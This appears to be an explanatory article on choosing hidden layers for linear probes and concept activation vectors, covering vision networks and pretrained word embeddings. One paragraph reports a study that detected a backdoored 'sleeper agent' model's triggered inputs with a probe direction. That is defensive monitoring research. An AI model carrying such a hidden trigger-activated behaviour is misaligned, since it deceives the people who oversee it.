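# Choosing Which Hidden Layer to Probe for Concepts, and Why Early Layers Suit Pretrained Word Embeddings

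## Concept directions, layers and linear probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. To test whether a network represents a human concept, such as stripes in a photograph or the truth of a sentence, researchers often collect one layer's activations and train a simple classifier on them to tell inputs with the concept from inputs without it. A concept may be detectable at one layer of a network but not at another.

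*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained classifiers on its intermediate layers. The classifiers predicted truth best from the middle layers. At layer 12, after some preprocessing, the classifier correctly labeled about 94% of a test set of simple true and false statements. In later layers, the information was either gone or in a form that this kind of classifier could not separate. Someone who had looked only at the last layers could easily have concluded that the model does not represent truth.

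The best layer to probe depends on the concept and the network's input. An image model starts from raw pixels, and no single pixel means "dog". A text model usually starts from word vectors that already encode meaning learned in training, so a concept carried by individual words may be detectable before later layers process them. Whether that is a good reason to probe early layers depends on what a layer is, how one finds a concept in it, and what a classifier's success proves.

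### Layers and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token in its embedding table. These vectors are layer 0. They pass through a series of identically built blocks, and the output of block ℓ is layer ℓ. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) number the layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this way in *Probing via Prompting*. The small version of GPT-2 has twelve blocks, so it has thirteen sets of activations, numbered 0 to 12.

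"The first layer" can thus mean layer 0 or layer 1, and the difference matters because the two layers can hold different kinds of information. At layer 0, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position. From layer 1 on, it can also depend on neighbouring tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features once a block adds information from the word "baseball" earlier in the sentence. Networks of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 has a relative depth of 1 in small GPT-2, which has 12 layers, but 0.375 in Llama-3-8B, which has 32.

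Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither part replaces what it receives. Both add to it, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

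$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Applying the formula over and over gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The original word vector $h_0$ is still a term in the sum at the last layer, but it may not be readable there, because later terms may outweigh or cancel it. Unless a block cancels it, the information from the embedding table stays in the sum. ResNet image networks add in the same way, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, except that their sum starts with pixels.

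### Computing a concept direction

Alain and Bengio's probes are linear classifiers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's. If the probe then detects the concept accurately in inputs it wasn't trained on, the concept is linearly readable at that layer.

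A linear probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned this into a method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They gather examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at layer ℓ, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept examples. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

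A cheaper recipe skips the classifier and subtracts one average from another:

$$u_\ell = \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ with the concept} \;-\; \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ without it}$$

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that the original CAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Some later tools instead subtract means to get the difference-of-means direction, a method that one comparison found 46 times faster on average.

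The two recipes can give different directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Three inputs with the concept give the activations (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4), and three without it give (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. But $x_1 - x_2$ is 2 for every input with the concept and 0 for every input without it, so the support vector machine separates the two groups with the line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. The direction perpendicular to that line is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference of means.

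The examples with the concept score 2, 4 and 6 along the first axis, and the others score 0, 2 and 4. A cut at 3 puts two of the six on the wrong side. The AUC (also written AUROC) is a common measure that needs no cut. It is the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first axis ranks six of the nine possible pairs correctly, ties two and gets one wrong, for an AUC of 0.78. The classifier's direction has an AUC of 1 because the classifier corrects for the examples' spread along the diagonal, which is unrelated to the concept. Subtracting the means does not correct for it.

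The classifier is not always the better choice. With a few dozen examples and thousands of dimensions, it can find a direction that separates the training set only by chance. And when the groups lie far apart, a cruder direction, such as the difference between their mean activations, is enough. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. MacDiarmid's team took generic prompt pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one prompt and no in the other, and subtracted the mean activations. The resulting direction identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, though the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

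A text model has a vector for every token, but a probe for a whole sentence needs a single vector, so both recipes require pooling first. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last. MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the last. In image models, pooling can also mean averaging over the height and width of the image, which Alain and Bengio did for one network because early layers can hold millions of numbers. Pooling loses information. For example, the average of the layer-0 vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" if those vectors don't encode position.

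### Reading a concept and responding to it

A direction in hand, one can ask whether the network's output responds to it. Write $g_{\ell,k}$ for the part of the network after layer ℓ, which turns the activation into a score for class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of input $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves along $v$:

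$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_{\ell,k}(h_\ell(x)+\epsilon v)-g_{\ell,k}(h_\ell(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_{\ell,k}(h_\ell(x))\cdot v$$

Kim and colleagues sum this up over all the inputs $X_k$ of a class. Their TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny sensitivity weighs as much as a large one. For example, four inputs of some class in the two-neuron layer might have the gradients (3, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Along the classifier's direction (1, −1), three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Along the difference of means, all four are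 positive, so the score is 1. Any set of random pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain each CAV, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a statistical test.

Whether a probe can read a concept at a layer is a separate question from whether the output responds to it there. Suppose the class score in the example depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient then lies along (1, 1), at a right angle to the CAV. Moving along the CAV therefore doesn't change the class score, even though the probe reads the concept without a mistake. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two questions for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*, and stress that a CAV concerns only the layer it comes from. They also mention that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy.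 When accuracy is poor, a high TCAV score is hard to interpret, because the output is responding to a vector that may not be the concept.

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores track what a network relies on. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Then they removed the captions from the test images, so a network should do well only if it had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks depended more on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, dependence on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the score. This is decent evidence, though it comes from a small and artificial setting.

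Another test is to delete the concept and see what breaks. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues trace to Yanai Elazar and colleagues, one subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If the model then does worse at its task, the deleted information mattered. If its performance doesn't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. The deletion can also be incomplete. In the two-neuron example, deletion moves the points with the concept to (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5) and leaves the others in place. The old probe now scores all six points the same, but a new probe along the diagonal still has an AUC of 0.67. The usual procedure is therefore to fit a new probe and delete its direction repeatedly.

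### Why depth matters at all

Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, and this puts a strict limit on what depth can do. The limit is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If $c$ is the concept and $x$ the input, then

$$I(c;h_{\ell+1}) \le I(c;h_\ell) \le I(c;x).$$

No layer of a network holds more information about a concept than the layer before it or the input. Yet in image networks, linear probes recognise objects far better from deep layers than from early ones. Alain and Bengio explain this apparent contradiction with the example of a lion. A photograph's raw bytes contain all the information about the lion that the picture does, but a person in danger could recognise the lion in time only from the picture. Similarly, a deeper layer can put information that is already present into a form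 that a linear probe can read more easily.

A later layer can make a concept readable by a linear probe without adding information. Suppose a layer has two neurons that are each 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them is on". The two values determine the answer, but a linear probe fails because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the next layer keeps both values and adds their product, $x_1x_2$, a linear probe succeeds, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when the concept holds and 0 when it does not. The product adds no information because it is computed from the two original values. Even untrained layers can help a linear probe. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the test error of linear probes from 8% to 2%.

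Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the distinction a formal measure. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear ones, and define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach, without $X$ and with it. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it is smaller, computation can create usable information. Their example is encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the topic, but to a reader without the means to break the code the encrypted one is worth about nothing. Work can of course go the other way too, and a later layer may scramble or drop what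 an earlier one made plain, as seems to happen with truth in Llama-3-8B.

The inequality applies to all the token vectors in a layer taken together, but text probes often read only one token's vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Ignoring position, its layer 0 vector is the same in both sentences, so no probe on that vector could tell the two roles apart. In deeper layers, attention has added information from the other words, so the vector for "love" can hold more about its role. Depth can therefore help a text probe in two ways, by rearranging what a token's vector already holds and by adding information from other tokens. Neither is needed when the word alone determines the concept and its word vector already has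 the right form for the probe.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

High accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear probe can predict the concept from this layer, but not that the network uses the concept. It also does not fully rule out that the probe has found something correlated with the concept instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Low accuracy proves even less. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that one point.

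A probe's accuracy may also come mostly from what the probe itself has learned, rather than from the network's representations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word.

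They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 model with a word-level layer and two contextual layers above it. On the first contextual layer, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real labels alone would not have shown that the second probe could memorise most of the random ones.

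The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to recover near the input, and that the probe on the first layer relies on it.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected this remedy. They argued that, in terms of information, learning the task and reading it off the representation are the same thing, so one should use the best probe available. Their measurements also matter for choosing a layer, because most of the information about part of speech came from the word itself. BERT, a contextual model from Google, yielded a higher estimate of that information than a control built from the word alone in only five of eleven languages.

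Li and colleagues found a different weakness. Accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random labels right on trained GPT-2 and 35.8% on a copy with random weights. Selectivity therefore partly reflects how easily a probe can recover word identity from a layer, which for lexical concepts is close to what one wants to know.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure what a deeper layer adds to layer 0. They give the probe both layers' vectors, then subtract the performance it achieves with layer 0 alone. By this measure, ELMo's first contextual layer still provides more part-of-speech information than its second, but the difference is 0.02 bits, compared with 0.04 in the plain comparison. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seems to fade with depth, but the part that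 fades was already present in layer 0, while the part that comes from context persists.

Control labels are still used, but adapted to the problem. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones score between 49.8% and 50.2%, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes reach at least 99.97%. A comparison of layers needs a flat control like this to rule out that some layers are merely easier to memorise from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the text, so that a probe cannot score well by detecting position. Difference-of-means directions need a different check because they involve no training that could memorise labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares them with both random directions and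 random labels, and measures each result against the spread of its own control.

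## Which layers of vision models hold which concepts

A pixel records the brightness of one spot in a picture, usually as three numbers for red, green and blue. A linear probe on these numbers can detect something with a fixed position, such as a white border. It fails to detect a dog, which can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in many colours, so no pixel is reliably brighter or darker when a dog is there.

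A strip of four pixels, each 0 (dark) or 1 (lit), shows the problem. Suppose the concept is "two lit pixels side by side". The strips 1100 and 0011 have it, while 1010 and 0101 do not. Whatever the probe's weights, its scores for 1100 and 0011 add up to $w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4$, and so do its scores for 1010 and 0101. The probe therefore cannot score both strips with the concept above a threshold and both strips without it below.

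One layer of a convolutional network is enough to solve this. The layer slides a filter, a small fixed set of weights, across the picture and records the response at every position. Suppose the filter computes $\max(0,\;x_i + x_{i+1} - 1)$ for each of the three pairs of neighboring pixels. The response is 1 where both pixels are lit and 0 everywhere else. The responses sum to 1 for 1100 and 0011 and to 0 for the other two strips, so a linear probe on the responses can separate the two groups, which a linear probe on the pixels cannot do.

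Vision networks build complex features from simpler ones over many layers. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges and blobs of colour, so a linear probe there can measure how much vertical edge a picture contains. The next filters take those responses as input and cover a larger area, so they can respond to several edges in a fixed arrangement. A probe can then detect textures such as stripes, which are made of many parallel edges. In later layers, contours and textures combine into parts, such as wheels and ears, and parts combine into objects. By the end of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, a grid of 224 by 224 pixels has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions, and a single position can respond to a whole dog. The probe computes the same kind of weighted sum at every layer, but later layers give it more useful features to add up.

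A linear probe can read colour before the first layer, because a summary such as the average redness of a picture is already a weighted sum of its pixel values. The only question is whether later layers keep this information.

### The early layer studies

Alain and Bengio measured how well object classes could be predicted at different depths of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear probe to predict the class from the output of each of the network's 16 residual blocks. A probe on the input misclassified 99% of new pictures, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once from one block to the next, by one point. More than half of the total improvement came in the last six blocks.

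Some of that improvement may come from the size of the probes. After pooling, the first block gave its probe 256 inputs and the last block 2,048, and a probe with more inputs can fit the data more closely. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 filters, so probe size cannot explain all of the improvement.

The choice of labels matters more, because the probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output. Training pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio call any separability in the layers below a by-product. A concept that played no part in training may not follow the same curve. A high-numbered layer may also come after layers that contribute nothing useful. In a deliberately oversized 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half, Alain and Bengio's probes found no useful signal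 in the skipped layers.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked at a much wider range of concepts. They assembled pictures, most of them labelled pixel by pixel, that covered 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials, 234 parts, 584 objects and 468 scenes. For each unit $k$ (one filter in one layer) they marked the places $M_k$ where its response was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those places with the area $L_c$ that the labels assign to a concept $c$:

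$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over all the pictures. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

Bau and colleagues applied this method to two copies of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. One copy was trained on objects and the other on scenes. Colours and textures dominated layers 1 and 2, while more detectors for objects and parts emerged in layer 5. Human raters agreed with the method's label for 37% of the interpretable units in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. Bau and colleagues think the layer 1 figure was low partly because their list of concepts had too few words for what the lowest units respond to.

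These results are about single units, but a linear probe can read a concept that has no unit to itself. Bau and colleagues showed this by randomly rotating the activation space of layer 5. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although a linear probe can read a rotated layer as well as the original. The lack of dog detectors in layer 2 is therefore only weak evidence that a probe could not find dogs there.

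Kim and colleagues tested this more directly, because a CAV is itself a linear classifier. They trained CAVs for a range of concepts at the layers of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and tested them on held-out images. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, as expected given that colour is easy to compute from pixel values. Accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose with depth. They call these accuracies only "lower-bound" estimates of where the network learns a concept, which is right because a failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

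Their TCAV scores, which measure a concept's influence on the output, also depended on depth. The "striped" concept influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. A concept for a person's race influenced the score for ping-pong balls, a bias that earlier work had noticed, and this effect grew stronger towards the output. Some scores were misleading. At one middle layer, "dotted" appeared to matter a lot for zebras, but the statistical test rejected those CAVs.

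### Textures during training

Textures are an intermediate case, since recognizing them takes more than pixels but less than recognizing objects does. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) tracked them through the training of a ResNet-50 using difference-of-means CAVs. These take so little compute that the study could recompute them for every texture in Bau and colleagues' collection after each of 90 passes through ImageNet, each time against 100 sets of random pictures. It did this at the end of each of the network's four stages (groups of residual blocks).

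Probe accuracy rose during training and jumped, along with the network's own accuracy, whenever the training procedure cut the step size to a tenth. The third stage had the largest share of readable textures throughout training, and the last stage had the lowest accuracies. Schmalwasser and colleagues also ranked the textures by their accuracy over the whole course of training and found large differences between them. "Wave" ranked first in the first stage, second in the second and 32nd in the last, while "lined" ranked near the top in every stage.

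Figures in the same paper make it doubtful that networks build up textures and then discard them. In a ready-made ResNet-50, CAVs from the last stage told textures from random pictures with 98% accuracy, against an average of 89% over five places: the opening layer and the ends of the four stages. If the last stage were the worst of the four in this network too, the other three would all have to reach at least 98%, and the opening layer would have to be at about 50%, which is guessing. The opening layer could be that poor, because Schmalwasser and colleagues did not pool the activations, so a stripe in a new place changes different activations. But the four stages would then differ by two points at most. They also tested seven other ready-made networks. In six, the last layer they measured beat the network's average, and in the seventh, Inception-v3, the two were equal. Textures can certainly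 still be read at the end, though they may well be easiest to read earlier, since an average can hide a peak in the middle.

The method used to compute a CAV can also distort a comparison of layers. After layer 10 of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a support vector machine read one concept with 95% accuracy, while the difference of means, which takes less compute, reached 55%. Anyone who had used only the difference of means would have ruled out that layer for that concept. The two methods differed by more than 25 points in 2.8% of all the CAVs compared, and the difference of means was more accurate in most of those cases.

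### Vision transformers

Most large image models are now transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through the same kind of blocks that language models use. Layer 0 is a poor place to look for objects because each patch vector there is just a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus a vector for its position. A linear probe on these vectors also computes a weighted sum of pixels, so apart from position, it can detect only what a linear probe on the pixels could.

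Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed all 13 layers of a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images. One probe predicted whether a patch contains a boundary drawn by human annotators. The other, used on photographs of rooms, predicted how far away the contents of a patch are. Sanghavi scored the boundary probe by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 for guessing, because 34% of the test patches contain a boundary. As a control, Sanghavi also probed a copy of the network with random weights.

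| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, random weights | Distance error, trained | Distance error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

The boundary score reached 0.817, close to its peak, after only three blocks. By the last layer it had dropped almost to the level of the random network. Sanghavi concludes that the network computes boundaries at layer 5 and distance two or three layers later, at layer 8. The measurements do not support that order, because the distance error is the same at both layers to four decimal places. The decline by the last layer is much clearer and affects both concepts.

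Sanghavi attributes the decline to the last block specialising in telling classes apart and discarding geometry. The decline may also have a simpler cause. This model classifies a picture from an extra token that stands for the whole image, and Sanghavi left that token out. The model doesn't use the patch vectors after the last block, so the training loss does not depend on what they contain. In either case, a researcher who probed only layer 12 would have badly underestimated what the model encodes about boundaries.

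### When the last layer is not the best

A classifier's loss depends only on its class scores, so concepts that distinguish pictures within a class are not useful to the final layer and can fade there. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, may have found an example. They took activations from just before the classifier in two ImageNet networks and compared each picture's pattern of activity with the average pattern for sleeping cats. Standing cats matched it about as well as other sleeping cats did. By the same measure, street scenes from Turkey and India differed clearly. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does not encourage a network to separate poses. They measured only this layer, because deeper layers tend to hold richer features, so pose may still be easy to read in earlier layers. A linear probe might also detect pose where a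 comparison of overall patterns does not.

The same problem affects encoders, models that people train on a broad task and then use for their activations in other tasks. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three large encoders layer by layer. AIMv2 learned by writing captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without any text. Their own model, Perception Encoder, learned contrastively, by matching each image's vector to the vector for its caption more closely than to those for other captions. They tested each layer on classification, questions about images, and spatial tasks such as finding objects and estimating distance.

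Each encoder's final layers did well on tasks close to its training, but performance on other tasks often peaked earlier. DINOv2's performance on reading text in images peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply. AIMv2 showed the same pattern on locating and tracking objects. Perception Encoder's middle layers matched or nearly matched AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, but Bolya and colleagues called its last layer "abysmal" for some tasks, such as locating the object that a phrase describes.

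To find out how this came about, Bolya and colleagues tested versions of a smaller model from successive stages of their training recipe. The improvements raised the best layer's object detection score by almost 10 points, while the last layer's score soon stopped rising. They suspect that about six layers at the end mainly compress the image into the single vector that has to match the caption. Captions rarely record exactly where things are, so this compression can lose location. Most of these tests used more elaborate readers than a linear probe, including detection systems and language models. They therefore show that the information is easier to use in the middle of the network, but not necessarily that a linear probe could read it there.

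Later encoders trained without text behave similarly. *Growing to See* (2026) reports that DINOv3 ViT-L, which has 24 layers, labels image regions best from layers 16 to 18 and estimates distance best from layers 17 to 20, at relative depths of about 0.7 to 0.8. Performance on both tasks then declines towards the output. The training procedure can change which layers are best, even between models with the same architecture and similar final scores. By layers 16 to 18, a ViT-L that started shallow and gained layers during training had come close to its final scores for classification and region labelling, while one with a fixed number of layers kept improving substantially after that.

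Published results conflict on which layer is best for classification. Skean and colleagues (2025) reported that middle layers help only in vision models trained to predict an image piece by piece, and that the last layer is best in others, including DINOv2. But Bolya and colleagues found that the last layer was not best in contrastive models, and Uselis and Oh found the same for an ordinary ViT when the test images differed from the training images. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve the conflict with nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 sets of labelled images.

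The last layer was the best one more often than any other, but less often when the images differed more from the model's training data. For photographs of pets, no other place in the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 gave higher accuracy than the output of the last block. For Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, the last block's output in the DINOv2 of the same size gave 59.6% accuracy, while the best place in the network gave 68.0%. Odonnat and colleagues also trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy ones, and found that the best layer was earlier when the images were more degraded. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) had already named this kind of mismatch as the main reason deep layers do worse.

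The position inside the block mattered more than the layer. In 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, the best probe read the values inside the MLP, before they return to the residual stream. The best probe read a block's output in only 5.9% of pairings. The MLP's inner layer is usually wider than the residual stream, which may explain part of this advantage. Odonnat and colleagues also used the test set to pick the best position, so the gains are upper limits for someone who has to choose in advance.

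One of their smaller experiments explains much of the disagreement. They probed every layer of a pretrained model on images unlike its training data, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Then they trained the model further on those same images and probed it again. This time accuracy rose through to the last layers, as it had in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, where the probes also predicted the labels the network was trained on. Deeper layers are generally better for concepts the network was trained to predict, on images like those in its training set. For an object it wasn't trained to label, the best layer is usually still in the second half of the network, but it need not be the last.

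## What a pretrained word embedding already contains

Unlike a vision model, a text model usually starts from vectors that already carry meaning. They often come from a pretrained word embedding, a table that gives each word or word piece one fixed vector. These vectors are learned beforehand, without definitions or labels, from which words appear near each other in large amounts of text.

This works because of the distributional hypothesis, the idea that one can discover what words mean from the words that occur around them. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) traces the hypothesis to a 1954 work by Harris. Someone who reads "the vet vaccinated the zorb" and "the zorb slept in its basket" can guess that a zorb is a pet. Given enough text, a program can learn a surprising amount about what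 words mean by counting which words occur near each other.

### From word counts to vectors

GloVe and word2vec are the two best-known methods for making word vectors. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from $X_{ik}$, the number of times word $k$ occurs in the context of word $i$. Dividing $X_{ik}$ by $X_i$, the total for word $i$, gives the probability $P_{ik}$ that a context word of $i$ is $k$.

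*GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* compares how often other words appear near "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about a twelfth as likely. "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, so their ratios were close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). The raw probabilities are less useful because "water" is much more common near "ice" than "solid" is, but hardly helps to tell ice from steam.

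Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted vectors from which one could recover these ratios. Each word gets a word vector $w_i$ and a second vector $c_i$ for its appearances as a context word. The natural way to compare two vectors is to subtract them, so they required that

$$F\big((w_i-w_j)\cdot c_k\big)=\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}.$$

The function $F$ has to turn a difference into a ratio, which the exponential does. That gives $w_i\cdot c_k=\log P_{ik}=\log X_{ik}-\log X_i$. The last term is the same for every context word, so a bias $b_i$ can absorb it. A second bias $\tilde b_k$ makes the formula treat words and context words alike:

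$$w_i\cdot c_k+b_i+\tilde b_k\approx\log X_{ik}$$

Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise the squared error of this approximation, summed over all pairs of words:

$$J=\sum_{i,k} f(X_{ik})\big(w_i\cdot c_k+b_i+\tilde b_k-\log X_{ik}\big)^2$$

The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. Pairs that never occur together make up 75 to 95% of all pairs and have a weight of 0, so they have no influence. A pair that occurs together once has a weight of about 0.03.

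To see what the difference between two word vectors contains, subtract the approximation for word $j$ from the one for word $i$. The context word's bias cancels:

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot c_k\approx\log\frac{X_{ik}}{X_{jk}}-(b_i-b_j)$$

The right-hand side is $\log(P_{ik}/P_{jk})$ if the biases have absorbed the totals as in the derivation. Otherwise, it is off by the same constant for every context word.

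Some invented counts for two words of opposite sentiment show how this works:

| | "loved" | "boring" | "film" | "Tuesday" | All context words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count near "wonderful" | 400 | 20 | 300 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Count near "terrible" | 25 | 80 | 150 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | |
| Log of the ratio | 2.08 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 | |

"Film" occurs twice as often near "wonderful" as near "terrible", but so do context words in general, and the biases of the two words differ by log 2 to account for this. The vector for "wonderful" minus the vector for "terrible" then has a dot product of 2.08 with the context vector for "loved", −2.08 with that for "boring" and 0 with those for the other two context words. Subtracting removes what the two words share, such as their use in talk about films, and leaves what distinguishes them.

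### Why concepts become directions

A concept direction has to be shared by more than one pair of words. If "superb" and "awful" have the same probability ratios as "wonderful" and "terrible" for every context word, including those in the table, then the vector differences within the two pairs have the same dot product with each context vector. Subtracting one difference from the other therefore gives a vector at a right angle to every context vector. With thousands of context words and only a few hundred dimensions, the context vectors normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is at a right angle to all of them, and the two differences must be equal.

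In real text the ratios agree only roughly, so the differences do too. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives the difference of means between positive and negative words, which is one of the two ways to compute a concept direction.

A linear probe can also use the counts directly. Suppose its weights are the context vector for "loved" minus the one for "boring". Its score for any word $i$ is then the log of the word's "loved" count divided by its "boring" count, plus a constant that is the same for all words. Ignoring the constant, the score is log(400/20) = 3.00 for "wonderful" and log(25/80) = −1.16 for "terrible", so a threshold at 1 separates them. Training can find weights like these from labelled examples, without being given the context vectors.

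Word2vec reaches nearly the same place by another route. It raises the dot product of words that occur together and lowers it for words paired at random. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that the ideal dot product is

$$w_i\cdot c_k=\log\frac{P(i,k)}{P(i)\,P(k)}-\log m,$$

where $m$ is the number of random pairs for each real one. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For two words $i$ and $j$, everything that depends only on $k$ cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is again $\log(P_{ik}/P_{jk})$.

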